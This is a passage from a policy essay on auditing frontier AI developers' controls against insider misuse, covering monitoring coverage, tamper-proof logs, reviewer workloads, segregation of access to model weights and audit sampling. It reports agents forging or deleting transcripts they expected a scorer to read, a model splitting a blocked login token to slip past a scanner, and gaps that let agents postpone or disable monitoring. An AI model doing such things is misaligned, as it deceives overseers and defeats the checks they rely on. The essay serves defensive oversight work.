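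OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most internal uses of its models, including every use that involves tools. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output from its most capable research models also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. This last safeguard is a good design against insiders too, because nobody can get unsupervised use of those models by crashing the halting system.

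Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes the company's monitoring in some detail, in an appendix on internal use that covers both checks after the fact and measures that block actions immediately.

So OpenAI appears to meet most of Adler's minimum and some of his more ambitious proposal. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing this requires at about 20% during development.

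### Measuring coverage

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) provides the best outside measurement of coverage. For three weeks from 21 July, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They could read the company's code, internal documentation and monitor instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. An auditor would need roughly the same access.

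A coverage figure depends heavily on what it counts. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents running on OpenAI's strongest models generally, the estimate was only 75% to 94%. The monitor did not yet cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task.

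The monitor also did not examine all eligible traffic. From May to July, it missed about 10% of eligible Codex traffic because it skipped events in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work. If 99.2% of traffic was eligible and the monitor missed a tenth of that, it examined about 89%. OpenAI staff had found this problem before the outsiders arrived and fixed it during their visit.

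Another gap was that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the check indefinitely. The evaluators could not determine whether any agent had done so.

These figures describe the system up to 21 July, and OpenAI's coverage has probably improved since. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI has told the evaluators that it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

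A criterion should therefore measure coverage as a share of all model use recorded on the servers, and count a session as monitored only if the monitor examined it. It should also require a separate coverage figure for unrestricted models. A company with 94% coverage overall might monitor none of the use of its most dangerous models if few people use them.

### Protecting the logs

The Hugging Face investigation also produced evidence about log integrity. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. According to Henry, the agents researched how to forge, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

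An insider with administrator rights might find this easier than the agents did. He might also leave the logs alone and turn off the monitor instead. Claims Journal reports that the outside evaluators found two settings that could turn it off for new agents.

A company can protect a log by immediately copying each entry to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. A separate team should run that storage. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. Neither measure reveals a session that never reached the log, but the comparison with the servers' records should. Changes to the monitor's settings, like changes to the access system, need a second person's approval.

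### Would it catch a misbehaving person?

Nearly all the monitoring described so far looks for misbehaving models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions during internal use. In one case, a scanner blocked it for using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions for signs that it is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user.

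When this monitor detects suspicious activity, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm seems false. This is reasonable when the model is disobeying the user, but a user who is doing something wrong also receives the warning and can dismiss it.

A monitor designed to detect disobedience by the model may miss insider misuse, because an unrestricted model that helps a researcher plan a cyberattack at her request is obeying its user.

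Developers' incident disclosures have the same focus. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. The report concerns actions that no one intended, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would notice an employee deliberately misusing a model.

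Some misuse by people would probably still trigger these monitors. The table below gives rough judgements, not test results.

| What the insider does | Would a monitor for misbehaving models notice? |
|---|---|
| Has an agent break into an outside system | Probably, because the act looks much the same whoever wanted it |
| Asks an unrestricted model for advice on a weapon | Probably not, because the model is answering as asked |
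| Has a model write training data for a secret loyalty | Perhaps not, because writing training data is ordinary work |
| Spreads a plan over several weeks | Only if it connects the sessions |

Coverage also matters here. OpenAI's November commitment covers all uses that involve tools and most that don't. Asking for advice requires no tools, so some of the second kind of misuse could go unmonitored.

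Extending the monitoring to staff should be much easier than starting from nothing, because logs already exist for most use and developers already screen customers' conversations for forbidden requests. They could screen staff conversations in a similar way and send the alerts to someone other than the user. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists interaction logging and monitoring techniques among useful disclosures, and also includes questions about governance mechanisms for employees. A developer's answers would help outsiders see whether it screens staff conversations.

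### Patterns across sessions

Even a monitor designed to catch misuse by people may not flag any single session. An insider preparing a cyberattack might make requests that security engineers make all the time, asking one day how a common kind of server handles logins, the next week for a summary of published flaws, and later for help with a broken script.

Forethought therefore proposes reviewing each person's use over time and comparing it with their role. A reviewer would have little reason to worry if a security engineer asked all three questions, but could reasonably want to know why if the virologist did.

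Developers already have some of the necessary technology. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that flags misuse of Claude spread across many requests from a business customer. Anthropic opened the service for public testing in November.

Comparing people's model use with their roles works less well when those roles are broad. Red-teamers ask for dangerous things as part of their job, and almost any question could be relevant to a chief executive's work. For unrestricted models, the purpose approved when access was granted is a better basis for comparison, because it is narrower than a job title and the user wrote it down beforehand.

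### False alarms and reviewer capacity

Misuse is presumably rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose staff have 1,000,000 sessions with internal models in a month, and 10 of them are misuse. A monitor that flags 80% of misuse and 0.1% of innocent sessions would produce 8 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions would be misuse.

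The workload depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms. The last column below assumes 20 minutes per flag.

| Rate of false alarms | Total flags | Share that are misuse | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,008 | 0.08% | 3,336 |
| 0.1% | About 1,008 | 0.8% | 336 |
| 0.01% | About 108 | 7.4% | 36 |

At 0.1%, two full-time reviewers, whom any frontier developer can afford, could just about keep up. One half-time reviewer would get through about 240 flags and could expect to see two of the eight true ones. The company could still truthfully report a detection rate of 80% while catching only 19% of misuse.

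A criterion should require enough reviewers to examine every flag by a deadline, and require the company to report any backlog. But a company with too few reviewers could meet the deadline by making the monitor less sensitive, so that it raises fewer flags and misses more misuse. To prevent this, the company should also measure how much misuse the monitor detects at the same settings it uses for real sessions.

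Reviewers can also reduce their work by looking at how many flags each person gets. Suppose the million sessions come from 2,000 people with 500 sessions each, and one person is responsible for all 10 cases of misuse. Each innocent person would get an average of half a flag a month from false alarms, while the misuser would get about eight flags. If reviewers looked only at people with four or more flags, they would almost certainly catch the misuser, along with three or four innocent colleagues. They would then investigate four or five people instead of about 1,000 sessions.

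This result assumes that false alarms fall at random and that the monitor has a good chance of flagging each instance of misuse. In practice, false alarms would be concentrated among virologists and red-teamers. Someone who misuses a model only once would also never reach four flags. A company should therefore review single flags when the possible harm is severe, and look for patterns among the rest.

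### A draft criterion

This draft extends the earlier one on recording sessions with unrestricted models. It is also an illustration, and its figures are arbitrary.

> Throughout the period, the company logged every session in which an employee, executive, contractor or outside evaluator used an internal model, including work that agents did for them. Each month it compared the log with the servers' records and explained every gap. Nobody could alter or delete an entry for two years, and no one person could switch off the monitoring or change its settings. The company screened every session for uses it prohibits for its customers. It also compared each user's sessions over the past 90 days with that person's role and approved purposes. Each quarter, people outside the monitoring team planted at least 100 sessions of simulated misuse. At its normal settings, the monitoring flagged at least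 80% of them, and at least 60% of each kind. A reviewer examined every flag within two working days, or within an hour if it was urgent. Reviewers did not report, directly or indirectly, to the people they reviewed, and could suspend anyone's access without further permission. An independent director handled flags about executives.

| Part | Evidence an auditor would seek | Example of a deviation |
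|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The servers' records of when each model ran, compared with the log | The servers ran 1,000,000 sessions and the log contains 988,000, with no explanation |
| Integrity | Attempts to delete a test entry and to switch off the monitoring with one administrator's credentials | The monitoring stops and nobody else has to approve |
| Detection | Results for the planted sessions, divided by kind of misuse | The monitor flags 85 of 100 overall, but only 7 of the 20 that spread a plan over several sessions |
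| Response | The time from each flag to a decision, and the reviewers' reporting lines on that date | A reviewer closed a flag about the head of her own department |

Each kind of misuse needs its own minimum because crude requests are easy to detect. A company that planted mostly crude requests could reach 80% and still miss nearly everything a careful insider would do. For the same reason, the auditor or another outsider should write some of the planted sessions and keep them secret until the test is over.

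OpenAI has arrangements that could support such tests. It already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These evaluators could simulate a malicious employee as well as a malicious model.

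Reviewers need the power to suspend a user's access without first asking the user's manager, because asking could take a day or the manager could be involved in the misuse. A mistaken suspension delays an innocent researcher by a few hours, which is acceptable if it seldom happens.

### Privacy, confidential work and research

Staff may reasonably object to a company reading their conversations with a model, because people ask models about their health, pay and difficult colleagues, even at work. If 0.1% of harmless sessions are flagged by mistake, an innocent employee with 500 sessions a month would have one flagged about once every two months. Most people would dislike this if a stranger then read the whole conversation.

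The company can reduce the intrusion on employees' privacy without logging less. Software can screen everything while people open only the flagged passages, and the system can record who opened them and why. Kovacs notes that with Anthropic's service for business customers, the data stay in the customer's own cloud, so the monitor's operator need not hold everyone's conversations. A developer could similarly keep staff logs where neither managers nor reviewers can browse them. It could also give employees an ordinary public model for private questions, with the same privacy that customers get. Labour law in some countries may require further limits.

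Confidential work is harder to accommodate. A company's lawyers may use a model to prepare for a lawsuit, and its personnel department may use one to investigate a complaint. If reviewers or auditors read those sessions, the company might lose legal protection for them or expose the person who complained. But the company should still log such work, because otherwise a chief executive could easily get the unmonitored use that Forethought warns about by labeling sessions "legal". The company could encrypt these logs and have an outside lawyer review any flags. Lawyers and personnel staff also don't need an unrestricted model, so nobody should be able to use one unmonitored by claiming confidentiality.

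Researchers may worry that monitoring will discourage legitimate work. Someone who studies biological weapons or deceptive models will trigger alarms constantly, and may start avoiding the most important questions or move experiments to tools that the company does not log. Connecting the monitor to the access grants would help, because a reviewer could quickly see whether a session matched an approved purpose. The reviewer should judge the match rather than leave it to an automatic check, because otherwise a well-worded grant would hide anything done under it.

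The most serious objection is that executives could use the logs against their staff. An employee might use a model to draft a complaint about a safety problem, and a manager with access to the log could read it before she sent it. Monitoring would then strengthen the insiders whom Forethought considers most dangerous. The company should forbid using the logs to judge performance or identify critics, and should keep confidential reporting channels outside the monitored systems. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting whether such channels exist for employees who believe that someone is trying to manipulate or coerce them. An auditor can test compliance with the ban by reading the record of who opened the logs and checking that each search began with a flag. If anyone, including an executive, searched for an employee's name without a prior flag, the auditor would count it as a deviation.

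## Segregation of access to model weights

Monitoring, approval rules and the register of training jobs all depend on the model running on computers the company controls. If the virology researcher had her own copy of the weights, she could run the model on a rented server to plan her cyberattack, and the company could not take the copy back.

Running a stolen model also costs very little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could prevent theft, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that generating a thousand tokens (pieces of words) costs less than half a cent. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

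Altered weights are dangerous even if they never leave the company. If someone replaced the main internal model's weights with a version that had a secret loyalty, everyone who used the model would get the altered version. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. The control objective for weights is therefore that no one can copy or replace them alone.

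### Six powers over the weights

"Access to the weights" can mean any of six powers:

- Read: open the weights unencrypted, as training and some research require.
- Copy out: move a weights file out of the storage system that protects it.
- Alter: change the file or put another in its place.
- Deploy: choose which file the company's services run.
- Manage keys: create and release the encryption keys that make a stored file readable.
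- Administer logs: decide what the logs record and who can edit them.

Most employees need none of these, because they use models through an interface and never touch the weights.

The six powers make 15 pairs. Segregation of duties requires the company to split up the dangerous ones, of which there seem to be eight:

| Pair of powers | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|
| Copy out and read | Take away a usable copy |
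| Copy out and manage keys | Take away an encrypted copy and unlock it |
| Alter and deploy | Put an altered model into service |
| Administer logs and any of the other five | Misuse that power and erase the evidence |

Some of the remaining pairs are unavoidable. An engineer who trains a model, for example, has to read its weights and alter them.

Control over logs is easy to neglect because it gives no access to a model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic acknowledged simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents but kept the details out of the public version. An auditor would want to know who at the company could use these methods.

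### Finding a forbidden combination

The matrix below shows how an imaginary developer might divide the powers in its written policy.

| Role | Read | Copy out | Alter | Deploy | Manage keys | Administer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Release engineer | | | | Yes | | |
| Storage administrator | | Yes | | | | |
| Key custodian | | | | | Yes | |
| Log administrator | | | | | | Yes |
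| Chief executive | | | | | | |

An auditor who checks only the permissions assigned to each job title can miss forbidden combinations that people inherit through group membership. Suppose a storage administrator who can copy model weights belongs to an on-call group that handles failures at night. Two years ago, someone added that group to a larger emergency group whose members can release encryption keys. The administrator inherited that permission, so he can now copy the weights out and decrypt them, even though nobody gave him access to the keys directly.

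To find him, the auditor has to work from actual permissions:

1. She gets a list of every copy of the weights, and checks it against the contents of the company's storage.
2. For each copy, she exports the permissions from the storage, key, deployment and logging systems. She expands every group until only people and automated accounts remain.
3. She assigns each automated account to the people who control it. An engineer who can rewrite the backup program can make it do anything its permissions allow, so its powers count as hers.
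4. She combines each person's accounts into one row and searches the rows for the eight pairs.
5. She repeats the search for earlier dates, using the history of permission changes, because someone may have held a forbidden pair for a single afternoon.
6. She watches the storage administrator try to unlock a dummy file. If he succeeds, the inherited permission works in practice.

A computer can do the comparison, so the auditor can check everyone who holds at least one power instead of a sample. Holding a forbidden pair of powers is a deviation, whether or not the person has ever used it.

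The matrix has no column for the power to grant the other six powers, which an administrator of the access system has. The auditor should therefore treat the administrator as holding all six, unless a second person must confirm each change.

The chief executive's row is also empty, which is correct but may be misleading. Reporting lines matter as much as permissions, because if the storage administrator and the key custodian both report to her, she could order one to copy the weights and the other to decrypt them. The safest arrangement is probably for someone she cannot dismiss to hold the keys or the logs.

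### Insiders in RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. It also listed example measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No specific measures |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Outside the threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level |
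| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Limits on how many people have access, and approval by several people for each full copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Logs that hardware protects from editing, and closer screening of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody may interact with the system alone |

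The measures for SL3 include numerical limits that an auditor could check. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. The people who approve each copy must include a senior executive, such as the head of information security.

But all 20 permitted people might also manage the keys, so limiting their number does not replace segregation. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so an auditor could use RAND's figures but would have to justify them.

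A company needs to limit total output as well as each researcher's output, because researchers could work together to remove the weights. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1,000-gigabyte model. But RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights may be a tenth of their full size or less. At a tenth, one researcher would need about eight years, and fifty working together would need two months. RAND's example of a total limit is 1% of the weights' size per year. For this model, that is 10 gigabytes, less than one researcher's yearly quota of 12.

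SL4 includes some measures that would help against senior insiders. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours, which gives others time to object. Staff also have instructions for going outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

RAND's study covers the theft of model weights but not their integrity. A company could follow all of the study's advice on preventing copying and still not notice that someone had replaced a model.

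### Later work on SL5

RAND has not revised its levels for weights, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its approach by proposing five separate levels for protecting research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation.

Other work has taken up integrity. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also make integrity a security objective. Their preliminary draft comes from a task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers, and it has several rules on segregation:

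- Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one must have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting.
- Technology should enforce this, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the systems.
- Systems with direct access to the weights run only code that the company has tested and signed.

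An auditor could test most of these requirements, but the company decides which operations are sensitive enough to need two people. Its own chief security officer may also certify that its facilities comply, which is weak protection against misuse by executives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have limited ability to vet staff and may need government help. The task force is preparing for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means few developers could meet the draft's requirements now.

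### When a developer excludes sophisticated insiders

Anthropic has its own scale, on which AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes protecting model weights against theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied this standard to Claude Opus 4. In the two reports mentioned earlier, Anthropic claimed protection only against unsophisticated insiders.

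Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has since recommended a higher target for the whole industry. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. Recommending this to the industry does not amount to claiming that Anthropic's own controls would stop its chief executive.

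*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It adds that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes some measures closer to SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run and a limit on outgoing data. The network enforces that limit, but SL4 calls for hardware to enforce it. An auditor would therefore ask who can change the network's settings.

RAND's definition of SL3 includes insider threats, and a disgruntled employee acting alone belongs at that level. But an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service may have a state's resources, and RAND considers states at SL4 and SL5. A developer could therefore be near SL3 and still admit that sophisticated insiders might defeat its security.

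If a developer excludes sophisticated insiders from its target, an auditor can still conclude that the developer met the target, but not that its controls would stop such insiders. The exclusion is not a deviation from the target, nor does it prove that the controls would fail. A competitor that never mentions sophisticated insiders may be no safer, and penalising the developer that disclosed the exclusion would discourage others from disclosing theirs.

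Criteria for "insider misuse" that left out the most dangerous insiders would probably fail the completeness test. The report would need a narrower title, and the exclusion should appear beside the auditor's conclusion. The company should also define beforehand which insiders count as "sophisticated" so that it can't put any successful thief in the excluded group after the theft.

Testing permissions avoids much of this difficulty, because even a fairly clumsy insider may be able to steal a model if the company gives him a forbidden pair of permissions. The storage administrator in the earlier example can copy and unlock the weights even if he is unsophisticated.

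### What a fingerprint can show

The fingerprints described earlier come from a hash function. One common function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and changing a single number in the weights almost certainly produces a completely different code.

The company calculates a fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and gives it to several parties, such as an auditor, an independent director and a government body. They can hold it safely because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Later, someone calculates the fingerprint of the weights running on the servers and compares it with the original held by those parties. If they match, nobody has changed the weights since the first calculation.

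If several parties hold the original code, an insider cannot replace it without being noticed. Someone independent also needs to do the later calculation, since anyone who had swapped the weights could report the old code again. At a reading speed of 1 gigabyte per second, checking a 1,000-gigabyte file takes only about 17 minutes.

RAND recommends a similar check for the software that protects the weights and suggests that companies could extend it to the integrity of the whole system.

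A fingerprint does not show whether the weights were sound when the company calculated it. If someone trained a secret loyalty into the model in May and the company took the fingerprint in June, later fingerprints would match it for as long as the altered model was in use. Only the records of training data and jobs, or tests of the model, could reveal the loyalty. A fingerprint does not reveal theft either, because a stolen copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

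Legitimate changes to a model also produce new fingerprints. Developers often compress a model to reduce its running costs, and they fine-tune many versions. Each version needs its own fingerprint and an entry in the lineage record. If the company accepted new fingerprints without such an entry, an insider could register an altered model as another version.

### A draft criterion for weights

This draft is an illustration, and its time limits are arbitrary.

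This criterion covers every copy of the weights of any model more dangerous than those the public can download, including unreleased, fine-tuned, retired and backup copies, and copies that cloud providers or other outside firms hold. The developer must meet the following requirements throughout the audit period. Anyone who can copy weights out must be unable to read them or manage their keys. No one person may have the power to both alter and deploy weights, and anyone who administers the logs must have no other power over the weights. People count as holding a power if they inherit it through a group, control an automated account that has it, or can grant it to themselves. Two people with different managers must approve every copy out, every deployment of new weights and every change to these permissions. Someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss must hold either the keys or the logs.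 Within a day of the end of training, the company must give a fingerprint of the weights to at least two outside parties. Each week, someone who cannot alter or deploy weights must compare the weights in use with the recorded fingerprints and investigate any difference.

The draft includes retired models because a model the company stopped selling last year may still be good at finding software flaws after the staff who guarded it have moved on to its successor. A retired model drops out of scope once anyone can download one that is at least as dangerous. The company could also delete the weights, or encrypt them so that decrypting them takes several people.

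Stray copies are another reason for the broad scope. According to *Security*, an undated talk that FAR.AI published, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's measures for SL2 already forbid this. An auditor should look for weights on employees' machines as well as in central storage.

Access by a cloud provider's staff is harder to restrict because they run the machines. If the developer keeps the encryption keys, those staff can copy the weights only in encrypted form. But the weights have to be unencrypted while the chips are using them. Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, uses hardware to protect data in use from whoever operates the machine. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial versions are still not designed to withstand physical attacks on the chips. An auditor could test who holds the keys, but would probably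 have to rely on the provider's SOC 2 report to assess who can enter the building.

### Research costs and small teams

Restricting access to the weights could make researchers' work considerably harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) requires full access to the weights, so it would not work through the restricted interfaces at SL3. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or work in an isolated room. Thiergart and colleagues would also forbid writing and running code interactively on systems with direct access to the weights, which is how many researchers work. Some of this research could help find secret loyalties, so a company that slowed it greatly might become less safe.

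RAND suggests better interfaces to reduce the conflict. For example, researchers could fine-tune a model through an interface that accepts data and returns results without exposing the weights. A company would have to build these tools first, so it should probably start by restricting permission to copy or deploy the weights, which few researchers need.

If a new model fails at 3 a.m., an engineer could return to the previous version without a second approval, provided that the previous version's fingerprint was already on the approved list. This emergency rule must explicitly exclude versions with known faults, or an insider could bring back a model that the company had withdrawn as unsafe.

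Even a small team can divide the six powers, because three people are enough to avoid all eight forbidden pairs. The first can read and alter the weights and manage the keys, the second can copy the weights out and deploy them, and the third can administer the logs. Covering each position day and night would take about five people, or about 15 in all, which a frontier developer can afford.

Making the three people independent of one another is harder than finding them. In a young company, all three may report to the same founder, and perhaps only two employees understand the storage system well enough to notice a suspicious request. An outside firm could hold the keys or run the log storage, though the company would have to trust that firm and depend on it during an outage. If this is impractical, one person may have to hold two roles that should be separate, and someone outside the team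 could review everything that person does. This is a weaker control because the reviewer might discover a theft only after the weights had been taken.

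## From test results to an audit opinion

An auditor with suitable criteria still has to gather evidence, decide which deviations matter and turn the results into an opinion. The most detailed public rules for this come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its rules cover financial audits and do not bind a SOC 2 auditor, but they are a reasonable guide because an examination aims for the same level of assurance as a financial audit, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2022).

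### Four ways to gather evidence

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a second person approves each grant of access to an unrestricted model. She can ask an approver how he handles requests (inquiry), watch him handle one (observation), or read the records of past approvals (inspection). She can also carry out a control herself, for example by repeating the company's comparison of grants with server records (re-performance).

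Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control works. An approver may describe a rule he no longer follows. Observation covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people are more careful when watched. Inspection can cover a whole year, but a record may show that the approver clicked a button without showing that he read the request. Re-performance is often the most convincing, but an auditor who repeats a comparison using incomplete logs will get the same wrong answer as the company.

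The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and warns that a larger amount of weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. An auditor learns more from one attempt to open an unrestricted model with the chief executive's account than from 50 employees' assurances that the chief executive cannot open it. For insider controls, the auditor also has to ask whether the person supplying the evidence depends on the person it concerns.

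### Design and completeness

The auditor tests a control's design before testing how it operates in practice. If the access system lets a manager's subordinate approve her requests, the control is weak even if everyone follows it, so there is little point in sampling approvals. To test the design, the auditor follows one request from start to finish and looks for ways the control could fail even if everyone obeyed the rules.

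A well-designed control can still fail in use. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. They add that an auditor can judge a control's design from policies and procedures alone. To judge whether it works in use, she also needs interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, logs.

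The auditor also checks that the list of records is complete before testing any of them. PCAOB's *AS 2315* applies the same rule to company accounts, because an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones.

A list drawn straight from the system can still have gaps, because someone has to write the query that produces it. If the query skips accounts in a group called "executives", nothing in the list will show that they are missing. The auditor should write the query herself or watch it run, compare the total with a second system, and check that the list includes a few accounts she found elsewhere.

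### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor picks n records at random from a large number and finds no deviations. If the true deviation rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the deviation rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

| Records tested, with no deviations | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
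|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The PCAOB's example fits this formula. An auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% may accept the result if she finds no deviations in 60 items, but two or more may be too many. One deviation in 60 would raise the upper bound to nearly 8%.

Sampling will probably reveal a manager who habitually approves requests late, but it works much less well for rare events, such as an executive bypassing the approval system once. If one entry in a log of 10,000 records a serious misuse, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to examine 9,500 entries.

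Some accounting firms may not think much about sample sizes. The AICPA has told accountants who review other firms' work that SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, sample sizes and tests for different clients do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). An auditor who applied a standard sample of 25 to every insider control would be making a similar mistake.

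### Testing every item by machine

Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, an auditor might examine every item when there are only a few large items, when a significant risk makes other methods insufficient, or when software can do the test. Insider controls often fit all three situations. A company may make only 200 copies of its weights in a year, all extremely valuable, and a script takes only seconds to compare every approval with the time of the copy. The PCAOB also considers sampling generally unsuitable for controls that depend on segregation of duties, which supports searching everyone's permissions for pairs that no one person should hold.

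A script can compare names, times and fingerprints, but checking whether a stated purpose made sense is hard to automate, so a person should read some of the records, including every grant to an executive and every grant for the newest model with no safeguards. The auditor cannot generalise from records she chose because they looked risky, so she also needs a random sample of the rest.

### Tolerances for rare, grave events

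The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable deviation rate might be 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on a control, and 10% or more when she has other evidence. These rates suit payments and invoices because a payment without a recorded approval is often proper, and most errors are small compared with the company's accounts.

The same 5% tolerance would be far too high for copies of model weights. A company that made 200 copies could make 10 without approval and still pass, even though a single copy in the wrong hands could cause all the harm the control exists to prevent. But 5% might be fine for the deadline on reviewing routine alerts. If a reviewer checks 50 of 1,000 alerts one day late and nearly all alerts are false alarms, the added risk is small.

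If the criteria also allowed no deviations for the most serious events, a large company would fail every year for trivial reasons, and its staff would learn to classify deviations as something else. A better rule might allow no *unexplained* deviations. Each explanation would have to rest on records that the person involved could not have edited, since a malicious insider could otherwise make up an explanation.

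### Grading deviations and choosing an opinion

The PCAOB has auditors look beyond the number of deviations and consider the cause of each one, such as a misunderstanding, carelessness or a deliberate act. Suppose two grants out of 400 lack a proper approval. If an approver misread the rota both times, the problem is probably confined to those two grants. But if an administrator added a friend to the list of approvers, the auditor has to doubt every record that this administrator could change.

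Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who cannot test an item she selected ordinarily treats it as a deviation. A lost approval record therefore counts against the company in the same way as an approval that was never given.

The auditor then decides whether the controls met the criteria "in all material respects", the wording in *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a summary of the AICPA's examination standard. A deviation is material if it could reasonably affect the decisions of the people who rely on the report. PCAOB's *AS 3105* describes four possible outcomes for financial statements, and attestation reports use much the same ones:

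- Unqualified opinion: the subject meets the criteria in all material respects. People often call this a clean opinion.
- Qualified opinion: the subject meets the criteria "except for" a stated problem.
- Adverse opinion: the subject does not meet the criteria.
- Disclaimer: the auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no opinion.

The choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion depends partly on whether the problem is pervasive. *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* defines pervasive effects to include those that spread beyond specific parts of the accounts or could affect a substantial proportion of them. An administrator who can secretly edit every log would be a pervasive problem for insider controls, because the auditor relies on logs for all four objectives.

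Disclaimers matter because developers have good reasons to restrict what auditors see. Under PCAOB standards, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client imposes a significant restriction. The restriction may come from a routine retention policy. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in December cannot test how the controls operated in March.

The AICPA is revising its examination standard, but the changes would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). The first audits under the Illinois law start in 2028, so they would probably use the current version, if they follow AICPA standards at all.

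### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on how long she has and what she can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Typical duration and access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Several model versions through an interface, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Whether staff follow the documents, and whether the company is hiding anything |
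| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
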